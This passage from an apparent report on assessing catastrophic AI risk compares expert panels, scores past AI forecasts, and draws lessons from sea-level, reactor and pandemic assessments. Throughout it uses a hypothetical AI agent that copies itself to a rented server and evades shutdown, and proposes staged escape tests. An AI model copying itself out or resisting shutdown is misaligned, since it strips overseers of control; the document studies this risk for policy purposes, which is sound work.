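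Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel doesn't explain how it chose and ranked its topics. They think it gives too much prominence to catastrophic risks and too little to the harms of existing AI systems. The second objection is debatable, since the panel has long passages on inequality, children's rights and neglected languages. But the panel says only that it focuses on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. Without a stated rule, critics who want either less or more about catastrophes can't check whether it applied its judgment consistently.

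They ask the panel to say how much agreement counts as a consensus, explain how it handles minority views, and use defined terms for confidence. The first request would be easy to meet. If 31 of the 40 members thought that an escaped copy could survive for months and nine did not, the panel could print those numbers with each side's reasons. A vote count may carry less weight with governments than a joint statement from scientists in countries that include the United States, China and Russia. But readers can't judge how much weight a joint statement deserves unless they know what the members had to leave out to reach it.

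The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will hold consultations and publish briefs on fast-moving issues, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. Its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. The plans on the page don't include a procedure for minority views. A brief on loss of control would be a good place to try one, since it would be shorter than the annual report and the members already know that experts outside the panel disagree about this risk.

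### Reading the four assessments together

The table shows what an official would find in each assessment.

| Assessment | Disputed scenarios | Likelihood and confidence | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Loss of control, possibly ending in extinction; four paths for AI progress | No probability for loss of control; medians for some forecasts of progress; gaps in the evidence described in words | Opposing views with reasons, but without names |
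| Hobbs and colleagues | Four paths for AI progress, with superintelligence as a variant | No probabilities; experts' expectations described in words | Range of views described, but without names |
| UN panel | Loss of control; one sequence of AI progress, without a stall | No probability for loss of control; a range for economic forecasts | A general disclaimer; rival estimates for the economy |
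| MIT study, as reported by IDM | 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons | Probabilities for each risk; spread described in words | Experts' differing priorities, as percentages |

The first three reports agree on a lot, but this is weaker evidence than it might seem, because many of the same people worked on them. The UN panel and Bengio and colleagues, for example, both use the idea of an evidence dilemma and treat loss of control as a serious risk. Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel, and was one of the nine experts whom the OECD interviewed. Six of the other eight were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and so were two more members of the UN panel.

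The overlap exists because few people have the right expertise and governments keep asking the same ones. The official still shouldn't count three reports as three separate opinions, just as an assessor shouldn't count two versions of one risk model as two models. The overlap also makes the differences between the reports more informative. The UN panel's co-chair had already put his name to a report that gave both the sceptics' reasons and a scenario in which progress stalls. The panel's own account omits both, but probably not because nobody on the panel had heard of them.

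## Whether past accuracy shows which AI models to trust

An official who can't tell from published reports whom to believe could check whose forecasts have been accurate so far. Nobody can score a forecast of an AI catastrophe yet, but researchers have scored forecasts of test results, revenues and other signs of AI progress. The assessor could give more weight to the models that did well on those forecasts, or drop the ones that did badly. That is defensible only if models that are more accurate on settled questions also tend to be more accurate about catastrophe.

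### The 2022 tournament and its first scores

The largest set of scored forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and could revise them. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more.

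Few people changed their minds after four months of this. The superforecasters still put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.38%, far below the AI experts' 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, Hadshar gives medians of 2.13% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

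| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four questions were independent, one could multiply the ratios between the columns to find that the outcomes were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. An assessor who started with equal weights and used Bayesian model averaging would then give the experts over 98% of the weight, and the pooled probability of extinction would be almost exactly their 3%.

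But the questions aren't independent. AI systems improved faster than people expected, and that probably explains all four answers. Treating the four questions as a single question with the average probabilities gives a ratio of about 2.5 and a pooled estimate of 2.3%.

Even that smaller shift depends on the assumption that the group with the better forecasts of test scores is also better at forecasting extinction. The experts' lead didn't extend to the other subjects. Across all the settled questions, the most accurate group beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and the actual 0.01 million. Perhaps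 the experts just expected technology to move faster, which happened to be right for AI.

In other contests, forecasters did better than experts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest for 2023, run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and experts underestimated it even more. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of such comparisons, found surprisingly few studies. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

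The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. This is the best available evidence on whether to give more weight to catastrophe estimates from forecasters with good records, and it doesn't support doing so. It isn't conclusive, because the accuracy scores combine AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices, and a forecaster could be good at predicting one and bad at predicting the other.

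### Scoring people before the future arrives

The tournament's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the organisers rewarded those who came closest.

People who did well on this tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of experts it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all experts, but that group had five people.

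An assessor who trusted these scores would move towards model B. Hadshar cites evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well also make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting one another, as they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have scored well because they know their colleagues.

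### Grading a written scenario

A written scenario can also build a track record if its writers include dates and numbers. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI progress from 2025 into 2027, when AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed scenario could be. They knew each added detail made the story less likely to come true as written. When they started writing, its dates were close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

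In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. It converted each numerical prediction into a pace of progress, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached only 74.5%.

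The 65% depends on how the writers combined the predictions. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of the 15 would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. The prediction about the length of coding task that AI systems could complete had two grades. That length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error.

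In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its grade to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from grading a different set of predictions. The writers dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, but they also dropped the computing power predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on schedule. The prediction of how much AI would speed up software research received one of the lowest remaining grades, partly because the writers now think they overestimated the speed-up at the scenario's start. They also thought a passage in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 looked like a miss.

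The writers published their estimates, so other people can check the arithmetic. However, the writers chose which predictions to count after seeing the outcomes. An outside grader who chose the predictions before the outcomes were known would produce a more trustworthy score. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions compare influential AI models with outcomes in this way.

Kokotajlo uses the grade to adjust his own forecast. If AI progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. Lifland instead moves his model's dates later to allow for mistakes nobody has noticed. He did the same with the previous model, moving its date for a similar milestone from December 2028 to 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to correct, but neither date can be scored until the milestone arrives.

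Forecasters err in both directions, so an assessor can't correct for their errors with a standard adjustment. In a survey about 2025, respondents overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the result was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Bengio and colleagues cite a median forecast for FrontierMath that was also too low.

All these grades measure speed. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the writers could grade their claims about capabilities and revenue, but that nobody can grade a claim that an AI system is aligned until something goes wrong.

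The same discussion includes an example of how models can be accurate on some estimates and badly wrong on another. A commenter quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on models by Cotra and Davidson, which came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But the models put algorithmic progress, the rate at which developers get more out of the same computing power, at 30% a year when it was nearer 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by 243. Checking only the spending and price estimates would not have revealed this error.

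### Why capability questions barely separate the models

Suppose that models B and E agree about how fast AI will progress and differ only about what happens after an agent has escaped. B gives the catastrophe 0.1% and E gives it 20%. Each time a question is settled, the assessor can update the odds that E is the better model:

new odds = old odds × (E's probability for what happened ÷ B's probability for what happened)

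Both models give the same probabilities on questions about capabilities, so the ratio is always 1, and settling even a hundred of these questions would not change the odds.

Small differences between two models' forecasts do little to show which model is better. Suppose E gives each of ten capability questions a 60% chance of a yes, B gives each 55%, and six turn out yes. The odds that E is the better model rise from 1 to about 1.05, which is a change from a 50% chance to 51%. If E's 60% is exactly right, the assessor would need about 450 independent questions of this kind to reach odds of ten to one, and the tournament has settled 38 so far.

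The tournament's participants disagreed in much the same way. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the full report found that the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

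Karger and colleagues think this pattern fits people who look for evidence confirming their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. It also fits people who honestly hold different theories about what powerful AI would do. B and E would produce the same pattern.

A survey after the tournament suggests that most of the gap between superforecasters and experts would remain even if both knew exactly when AGI would arrive. It asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and to estimate the probability of extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without that assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. The comparison is rough because the two questions defined extinction slightly differently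 and fewer than 25 experts answered.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is no better a test. The experts gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 0.73%. Theasserted chance of no such catastrophe was therefore 95% for the experts and 99.27% for the superforecasters. The ratio between these is only 1.04, so 28 years without one would hardly favour either group.

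### What the record can support

Past accuracy is useful for judging claims about AI capabilities over the next few years. In the tournament, the median of many forecasters was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which suggests using the median. Individual participants also failed to beat a plain continuation of the trend, which suggests comparing any forecast with one. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, so an assessor should be less confident that such rules will keep doing well for AI.

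An assessor can use a record of accuracy about capabilities without letting it decide the catastrophe figure, by splitting each model at the threshold where AI agents become able to escape. Suppose B and E also differ about timing. B gives a 10% chance that agents reach the threshold within ten years and a 1% chance of catastrophe if they do, so its overall chance is 0.1%. E gives 50% and 40%, so its overall chance is 20%. If E's builders have been much more accurate about capabilities, the assessor can use E's 50% in both models. B's result then rises to 0.5%, and the gap between the models shrinks from a factor of 200 to a factor of 40. The remaining gap comes from the difference between 1% and 40%, and the record contains no evidence about that.

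Dropping B because its builders expected slower progress would discard both its timing and its 1% estimate. That would be justified only if the 1% also depended on the failed prediction. For example, B's builders might think that escaped agents are harmless because they can't break into well-defended computers. If agents then broke into such computers, the reason for the 1% would no longer hold, even if B had predicted test scores accurately.

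People who make the same benchmark forecasts can also disagree about what the benchmarks mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But it notes that someone could expect human-level AI later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, and describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company. A rising score would be weak evidence against that person's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive.

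### Questions that would separate the models

A question is useful if the models' predictions differ widely and someone can check the answer before the catastrophe. The table compares three questions for models B and E, with invented probabilities in the first two rows.

| Question | Model B | Model E | Odds for E after a yes | Odds for E after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI agent complete a month-long software project by the end of 2027? | 55% | 60% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
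| Would an escaped copy still be running after 30 days of attempts to shut it down? | 2% | 50% | 25 | 0.5 |
| Will the catastrophe happen within ten years? | 0.1% | 20% | 200 | 0.8 |

The odds start at 1, and anything below 1 favours B. A yes to the third question would separate the models best, but it would come too late to be useful. The second question separates them almost as well and is much safer to ask. It resembles a crux that the sceptics and the concerned group found in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, about AI systems that copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

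Such questions are hard to find. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and few short-term outcomes are good proxies for long-term ones. One of the tournament's 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result would be nine-to-one evidence in favour of the experts' forecasts, but only on when AGI arrives.

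Forecasters already name evidence that would change their minds about timing. A reply under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists a clear acceleration in METR's trend and solid measurements of how much AI speeds up coding. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes the company had also predicted what would happen along the way. Catastrophe modelers could also name evidence that would change their minds about the steps after the threshold.

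Many of those steps need conditional questions, such as "If an AI agent copies itself to a rented server without permission before 2028, will the copy still be running 30 days later?" Sarma and colleagues recommend such questions for comparing policies. These questions also let two modellers compare their views on how likely the copy is to survive, even if they disagree about how likely an escape is. But nobody can score the answer if no agent escapes, so the assessor should prefer conditions that researchers can stage. For example, a company could plant a harmless copy on a rented server and ask a separate team to find it and shut it down.

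Builders of either model can dispute the result of a staged test. If the team finds the copy within days, E's builders can reply that a more capable system would have hidden better. If the copy survives, B's builders can reply that nobody tried as hard as they would in a real emergency. Either reply could be right, so before the test the assessor should ask both groups of builders what probability of catastrophe they would give after each result. If a group would give the same figure either way, it should explain which later step its estimate depends on, and the assessor can then look for a way to test that step.

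## What happened in other fields when disputed scenarios were omitted or included

Until somebody runs such a test, the assessor may omit a real danger by leaving the escaped copy out of her report, or raise a false alarm by including it. People who want to report only well-supported outcomes think false alarms do more damage, while people who want to report severe outcomes think omissions do. Assessors of sea-level rise, nuclear reactors and pandemics have faced the same choice, and we know some of what happened afterwards.

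### A sea-level range without fast-moving ice

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. It based this range on models of how water expands as it warms, how glaciers outside the polar regions melt and how ice sheets gradually respond. It assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea from Greenland and Antarctica at the recently observed rate. It left out any further acceleration and said so in a note beside the figures.

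The IPCC's authors knew that ice could start flowing faster. Between 31 January and 5 March 2002, a large section of Larsen B, an ice shelf (the floating edge of an ice sheet) on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up. The glaciers behind it then flowed faster. Ice-sheet models could not reproduce the break-up or its effect on the glaciers, so, as with model A, the lack of rapid ice loss in their results was not evidence that rapid loss wouldn't happen.

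Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers then anchor on the published numbers. According to long extracts in Grist, the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise appeared less uncertain than those in its 2001 report, and the top of the range was lower, although scientists had just learned that they understood ice sheets less well than they had thought. The 2001 summary had estimated how much the West Antarctic Ice Sheet might add after 2100, but the 2007 summary did not, even though that ice sheet could raise the sea by about 5 metres.

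The IPCC's authors could have asked experts for estimates or extrapolated from observations. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a set of letters in reply, called several of Oppenheimer and colleagues' statements misleading and disputed the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC's authors to understate the risk.

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, later interviewed people about the decision. They found that new observations were the main reason for dropping the estimate, but that new writing teams and a new chapter structure had made agreement harder. According to extracts that the climate scientist Curry (2012) published in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, none of the interviewees mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. This weakens the explanation that Oppenheimer himself had helped to put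 forward five years earlier.

The extracts also show that the omission was avoidable. In the same assessment, other authors had printed the full spread of diverging results for climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet warms in response to carbon dioxide. O'Reilly and colleagues think the ice-sheet authors may have been right not to force a consensus, but could have published the range of possible numbers and said that they disagreed. Curry would go further and include back-of-the-envelope estimates, with a likelihood in words where possible. She would also have each new report explain what had changed since the last one, including any increase in uncertainty.

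It is much harder to show that the omission did any damage. O'Reilly and colleagues think the numbers overshadowed the caveat for many readers. To show damage, someone would have to find, for example, a sea wall that engineers built too low because of the 59 cm figure. The range is for 2100, so most of the consequences are still to come. The climate scientist Hansen (2007) saw this delay as the danger, because scientists who are too cautious about ice sheets may help lock in future disasters.

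Oppenheimer and colleagues also describe an omission that observations exposed much sooner. From 1974 onward, scientists used models of reactions between gases to project how much of the ozone layer industrial chemicals would destroy. Most researchers had discounted heterogeneous reactions, in which gases react on the surfaces of particles, and nearly all the models left them out. In 1985 scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, which was later explained by the missing reactions. Some scientists had worried about these reactions, but assessments had generally played down the doubt. Governments agreed to restrict the chemicals in 1987. Nobody knows how much earlier they would have acted if the assessments had described the missing reactions, so even in this case the harm from the omission can't be measured.

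### A sea-level scenario that may be wrong

In its 2021 *Summary for Policymakers*, the IPCC took the opposite course and warned that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. It kept this figure out of its main range and presented it as a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", meaning a scenario it considered improbable but too damaging to leave out. *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice …* (Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that the storyline has twice as much sea-level rise by 2100 as all the other projections, and more than 15 metres by 2300.

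The extra rise depends on marine ice cliff instability, a runaway process that nobody has observed. An ice shelf collapses and leaves a cliff of ice standing in the sea. If the cliff is tall enough, it breaks under its own weight. The ice further inland is thicker, so the next cliff is taller and breaks too, and the retreat sustains itself.

When the IPCC included the storyline, every projection with the process came from a single ice-sheet model. In that model, ice cliffs start to fail at 80 metres above the water and retreat by up to 10 metres a day once they are taller than 100 metres. Its builders based this simple rule on limited observations of two glaciers. In 2016 they projected that Antarctica alone could raise sea level by up to 1 metre by 2100, and they later cut this to about 0.35 metres. An assessor who required well-tested evidence would have left the storyline out.

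Morlighem and colleagues then tested the mechanism with three ice-sheet models and a newer rule, in which cliffs fail only above 135 metres and retreat faster and faster as they get taller. When they removed all the floating ice in front of Thwaites Glacier at once and ran the models for 100 years, the glacier's front stayed near its starting position. In a second experiment, they first made the glacier retreat for 50 years into a deeper basin, where the cliffs would be taller. It retreated slightly further and stopped, because the ice behind the cliff sped up and thinned, which lowered the cliff. The cliffs would have had to break away 25 times faster to start an unstoppable retreat.

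Agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three used the same rule for when cliffs fail. Morlighem and colleagues chose the harshest settings they could, but they acknowledge that the rule itself probably makes cliffs too stable.

Satellite measurements support that suspicion. In *Empirical constraints on ice-cliff calving*, Needell, Walker and Bassis (2025) compiled 15,015 observations of cliff heights in Antarctica and Greenland. The average cliff was a little over 30 metres tall. They also estimated how fast ice was breaking away at four glaciers with unusually tall cliffs. Cliffs about 100 metres tall broke away at more than three times the rate in the original rule. The newer rule gives the observed rates only for cliffs nearly twice as tall. But all the glaciers eventually stabilised, Needell said in SciTechDaily's *Something Unexpected Is Happening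 to Antarctica’s Collapsing Ice Cliffs*, which covers the study's publication in *Science* in October 2026.

A simplified calculation shows how a cliff can collapse faster than expected without starting a runaway retreat. Suppose the front of a glacier retreats by r metres a year, and the ice gets thicker by g metres for each metre inland. The retreat then exposes ice that is r × g metres thicker each year. Meanwhile the ice stretches as it flows, and loses a share s of its thickness h each year. The front gets thicker only if

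r × g > s × h

In an invented example, an ice front 800 metres thick retreats 3,000 metres a year into ice that thickens by 1 metre every 100 metres inland. The retreat adds 30 metres of thickness a year, but thinning of 5% a year removes 40 metres, so the cliff shrinks and the retreat slows. If the ice thickened twice as steeply inland, the gain would be 60 metres and the cliff would grow.

The original rule uses only the cliff's height and omits the quantities that decide whether the retreat continues. Adjusting the 80-metre figure would not remove this structural uncertainty. Sun and Gudmundsson (2026), in *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, put the original rule into a more detailed model and found another sign of the problem. In the model, the tallest fronts soon stopped retreating, while slow-moving ice retreated in places where no such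 retreat is happening in reality.

These studies make the storyline less credible but don't refute it. Needell and colleagues measured rates at only four glaciers over a few years, and see no reason tall cliffs could not form in the future where the ice thickens more steeply inland. Morlighem and colleagues stress that they have not shown the ice sheet to be stable, since it could still retreat over several centuries by a different process.

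The storyline would have met all four earlier conditions for a poorly supported scenario. It had a stated mechanism and severe consequences, nobody had refuted it, and it could change decisions about coasts. Its label was less satisfactory, because the IPCC called the outcome unlikely while having low confidence in the projections behind it. It is not obvious how anyone could know the outcome is unlikely if ice cliffs are too poorly understood to rule it out.

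Including it may have led to unnecessary spending and disruption if the mechanism is wrong. Morlighem told SciTechDaily that planners often look at the highest projections when they consider building sea walls or moving people away from the coast, and that such projections were "actually changing people's lives". Measuring the waste would require finding walls or relocations that planners would have rejected without the 2-metre figure. Some higher walls could still prove useful if the sea reaches the same level a century later.

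Researchers continue to find processes that the models lack. A study of Thwaites Glacier let tides push warm seawater several kilometres further under the ice than earlier models did. This doubled the glacier's projected contribution to sea-level rise by 2100, from 15 to about 30 mm, according to Yeni Şafak's *Thwaites Glacier melting faster, could double sea-level rise*. Eric Rignot, a co-author of the study, blamed "missing physics" for most projections' difficulty in matching the glacier's rate of ice loss, as quoted in London Business News' *‘Doomsday Glacier’ deteriorating twice as fast as feared*. Although the contribution doubled, the additional 15 mm is tiny beside the additional metre or so in the cliff storyline, so assessors should judge an omission by how much it changes the total.

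Some of the fast changes don't fit either account. Hektoria Glacier, on the Antarctic Peninsula, retreated about 25 km between January 2022 and March 2023. The researchers who studied it think seawater got under ice resting on a gently sloping plain. NZ Herald's *Scientists record unprecedented Hektoria Glacier retreat in Antarctica study* also quotes a scientist who says the retreat was much less unusual if the ice was already floating. So the cliff storyline could be wrong about the mechanism but right that ice can disappear faster than the main projections allow.

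### Climate models that ran too hot

Several of the newest climate models considered in the 2021 report projected more warming from carbon dioxide than other evidence supported. Averaging all the models equally would have raised the main projection. Instead, the IPCC compared the models with past warming and other evidence about climate sensitivity, and used the results to narrow the range. It still discussed very high warming as a separate, unlikely possibility.

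In 2022 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues warned in *Nature* that other researchers were still weighting all climate models equally. Studies that did this could project a given amount of warming too early and overstate the resulting damage to crops or coasts. They suggested reporting what happens at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, because a model that warms too fast may still describe a 2°C world reasonably well. An AI assessor could similarly describe what might follow once agents can escape, without relying on any one model's predicted date.

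This dispute was about how much weight to give models that everyone had already seen, so we can't learn from it what happens when a report leaves a scenario out. Climate scientists could also test the hot models against a long temperature record, but there is no comparable record for the later steps of an AI catastrophe. An assessor who discards model E for "running hot" would therefore only be guessing that it does.

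### A reactor accident that was already in the model

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which used event trees to estimate the risk from accidents at nuclear power stations. It concluded that the risk to the public was very small compared with many familiar dangers. In 1978 a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study. The committee supported the use of event trees but found that the study had greatly understated its error bounds, and could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low.

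The following March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted. The building around the reactor held in most of the radioactive material.

The 1975 study included small leaks and operators' mistakes, although people sometimes say that the experts had left this kind of accident out. It found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. But the public argument was mostly about its reassuring estimate of the total risk. Listing a scenario evidently isn't enough if nobody uses the list to decide what to check.

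The Three Mile Island accident is evidence that the calculated probability was too low, because one accident is about ten times as likely if the true rate of a rare event is ten times the estimate. The accident doesn't show how far off the estimate was, because it would also be evidence for a true rate twenty times the estimate, and it happened at a reactor of a different design from the two that the study had examined. The Lewis committee's criticism is more useful to an AI assessor because the reviewers found the overconfidence by reading the study, before the accident happened.

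### Two pandemics in Britain

British emergency planners use a "reasonable worst case", the worst version of an event that they consider plausible enough to prepare for. It is a planning figure, not a forecast. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the government published a reasonable worst case of tens of thousands of deaths in the UK. The virus turned out to be much milder, and recorded deaths were in the hundreds.

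Planners chose the worst case when they had little information about how often the virus killed. It would have been far too high as a prediction, but a worst case that is regularly exceeded is useless for planning. If it had a 1% chance of coming true, the death toll should fall below it 99 times in 100, so one pandemic can't show whether the figure was too high. The episode illustrates why a worst case should be reported with a best estimate, since a reader who sees only one number will probably treat it as the expected one.

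The UK's Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had relied on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had planned mainly to cope with its effects instead of preventing the disease from spreading. The national list of risks also included a new infectious disease, so the right kind of event was on the list, as at Three Mile Island. But planners had assumed an outbreak much smaller than Covid-19, too small to justify the preparations that the country later needed.

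The trouble came from treating one severe scenario, pandemic influenza, as if it stood for all the others. The Inquiry found that influenza stayed at the centre of the plans for the decade after the false alarm of 2009, so the false alarm probably had not taught officials to ignore warnings. An AI assessor could repeat the mistake by including the scenario of an escaped copy and then letting the official prepare only for escaped copies. The case can't show how many lives a broader plan would have saved, since a better plan does not guarantee a better response.

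### The omissions that nobody studies

Tallying these cases can't show whether it is better to omit or include disputed scenarios, because the cases are not a random sample. Suppose assessors omitted 1,000 disputed scenarios, and 10 of them later caused serious harm. Historians write about nine of those 10, but only about one in a hundred of the 990 that came to nothing. Someone who collects the case studies will find about 19, nine of them involving serious harm, and may conclude that omitting a scenario leads to serious harm nearly half the time, when the true figure in this example is 1%.

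The record of false alarms has a similar bias. People remember the expensive ones and forget the many risk-register entries that cost almost nothing to print. Successful warnings can also look like false alarms. If a government requires companies that rent out computers to check their customers, and no escaped copy of an AI ever survives, critics will say the danger was imaginary and nobody will be able to prove them wrong.

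The two sea-level reports make the fairest comparison because the same organisation faced the same doubts about the same ice sheet. The 2007 omission affected everyone who read the main estimate, since it made the top of the range look lower than the evidence justified. In 2021 the dubious storyline didn't change the main estimate, so it could mislead only people who used it without its label. This difference in what readers learned is a reason to include such a scenario separately, but it doesn't show which report did more damage.

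The damage also depends on how easily people can correct a mistake. Engineers can often raise a sea wall later if the sea rises faster than they expected, so leaving the worst case out of today's plans may be tolerable. An official who learns about the escaped copy only after it has escaped may be unable to correct the mistake. But a false alarm that leads to customer checks at rental companies does far less harm, and is far easier to reverse, than one that leads to a halt in AI development. The same scenario could therefore be worth including in a decision about customer checks but too weak to justify a halt.

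## How decision-makers respond to reported disagreement

Including the escaped copy in a report helps only if the official who reads it makes a better decision as a result. People who want to report the disagreement between models assume that she will. Their critics fear that she will respond to four conflicting estimates by putting off the decision, losing trust in the assessor, or picking the estimate that suits the policy she already wanted. An assessor who shared those fears would report the pooled 6.5% and put the four estimates in an appendix.

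Experiments can test these fears. Most of the relevant ones involved members of the public and topics other than AI, but a few involved insurers or government staff.

### Trust in a number and trust in its source

Assessors seem to lose little trust by admitting uncertainty if they express it in numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text, for example that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. Some read only that figure, while others also read either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 for the figure alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the statement.

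Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the figure alone, and a sentence lowered it by 0.55. If answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the range trusted the number about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of those who saw only the figure, and the average reader of the sentence about as much as someone at the 29th.

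Readers should trust a number less when they learn it is uncertain, so some of this fall is no cause for concern. Losing trust in the people who produced the number would be worse, because readers might then ignore their next report too. Trust in the source fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the sentence but by only 0.03 with the range, a drop that could be due to chance.

Trust also depended on whether a range appeared with a central figure. In one experiment, people read about a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Giving the range beside the 116,000 did not significantly lower trust in the number, but giving the range alone did. In the five-model example, this favours "6.5%, with estimates from 0.1% to 20%" over "between 0.1% and 20%". The word "estimated" did not lower trust, but readers who saw only that word did not notice any uncertainty.

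In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website answered questions about the unemployment rate it reported. Those who saw 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1% thought the rate was less certain than those who saw only 3.9% did, but they trusted the rate and the statisticians just as much.

AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers about the future, concludes in its *Paper Summary* that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That is a fair conclusion for official statistics, but no participants in these experiments read a forecast or learned that experts disagreed. The ranges they saw were also far narrower than 0.1% to 20%.

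### When experts disagree

Readers react worse to disagreement than to numerical ranges or probabilities. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) covered 48 publications with 68 experiments and 38,947 participants, including the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. They sorted the messages by the type of uncertainty mentioned: a gap in knowledge, a numerical range or probability, disagreement among experts or studies, or the chance that later research will overturn current findings. Ranges and probabilities never had a negative effect. Disagreement had a negative effect in 17 of the publications and never had a positive effect.

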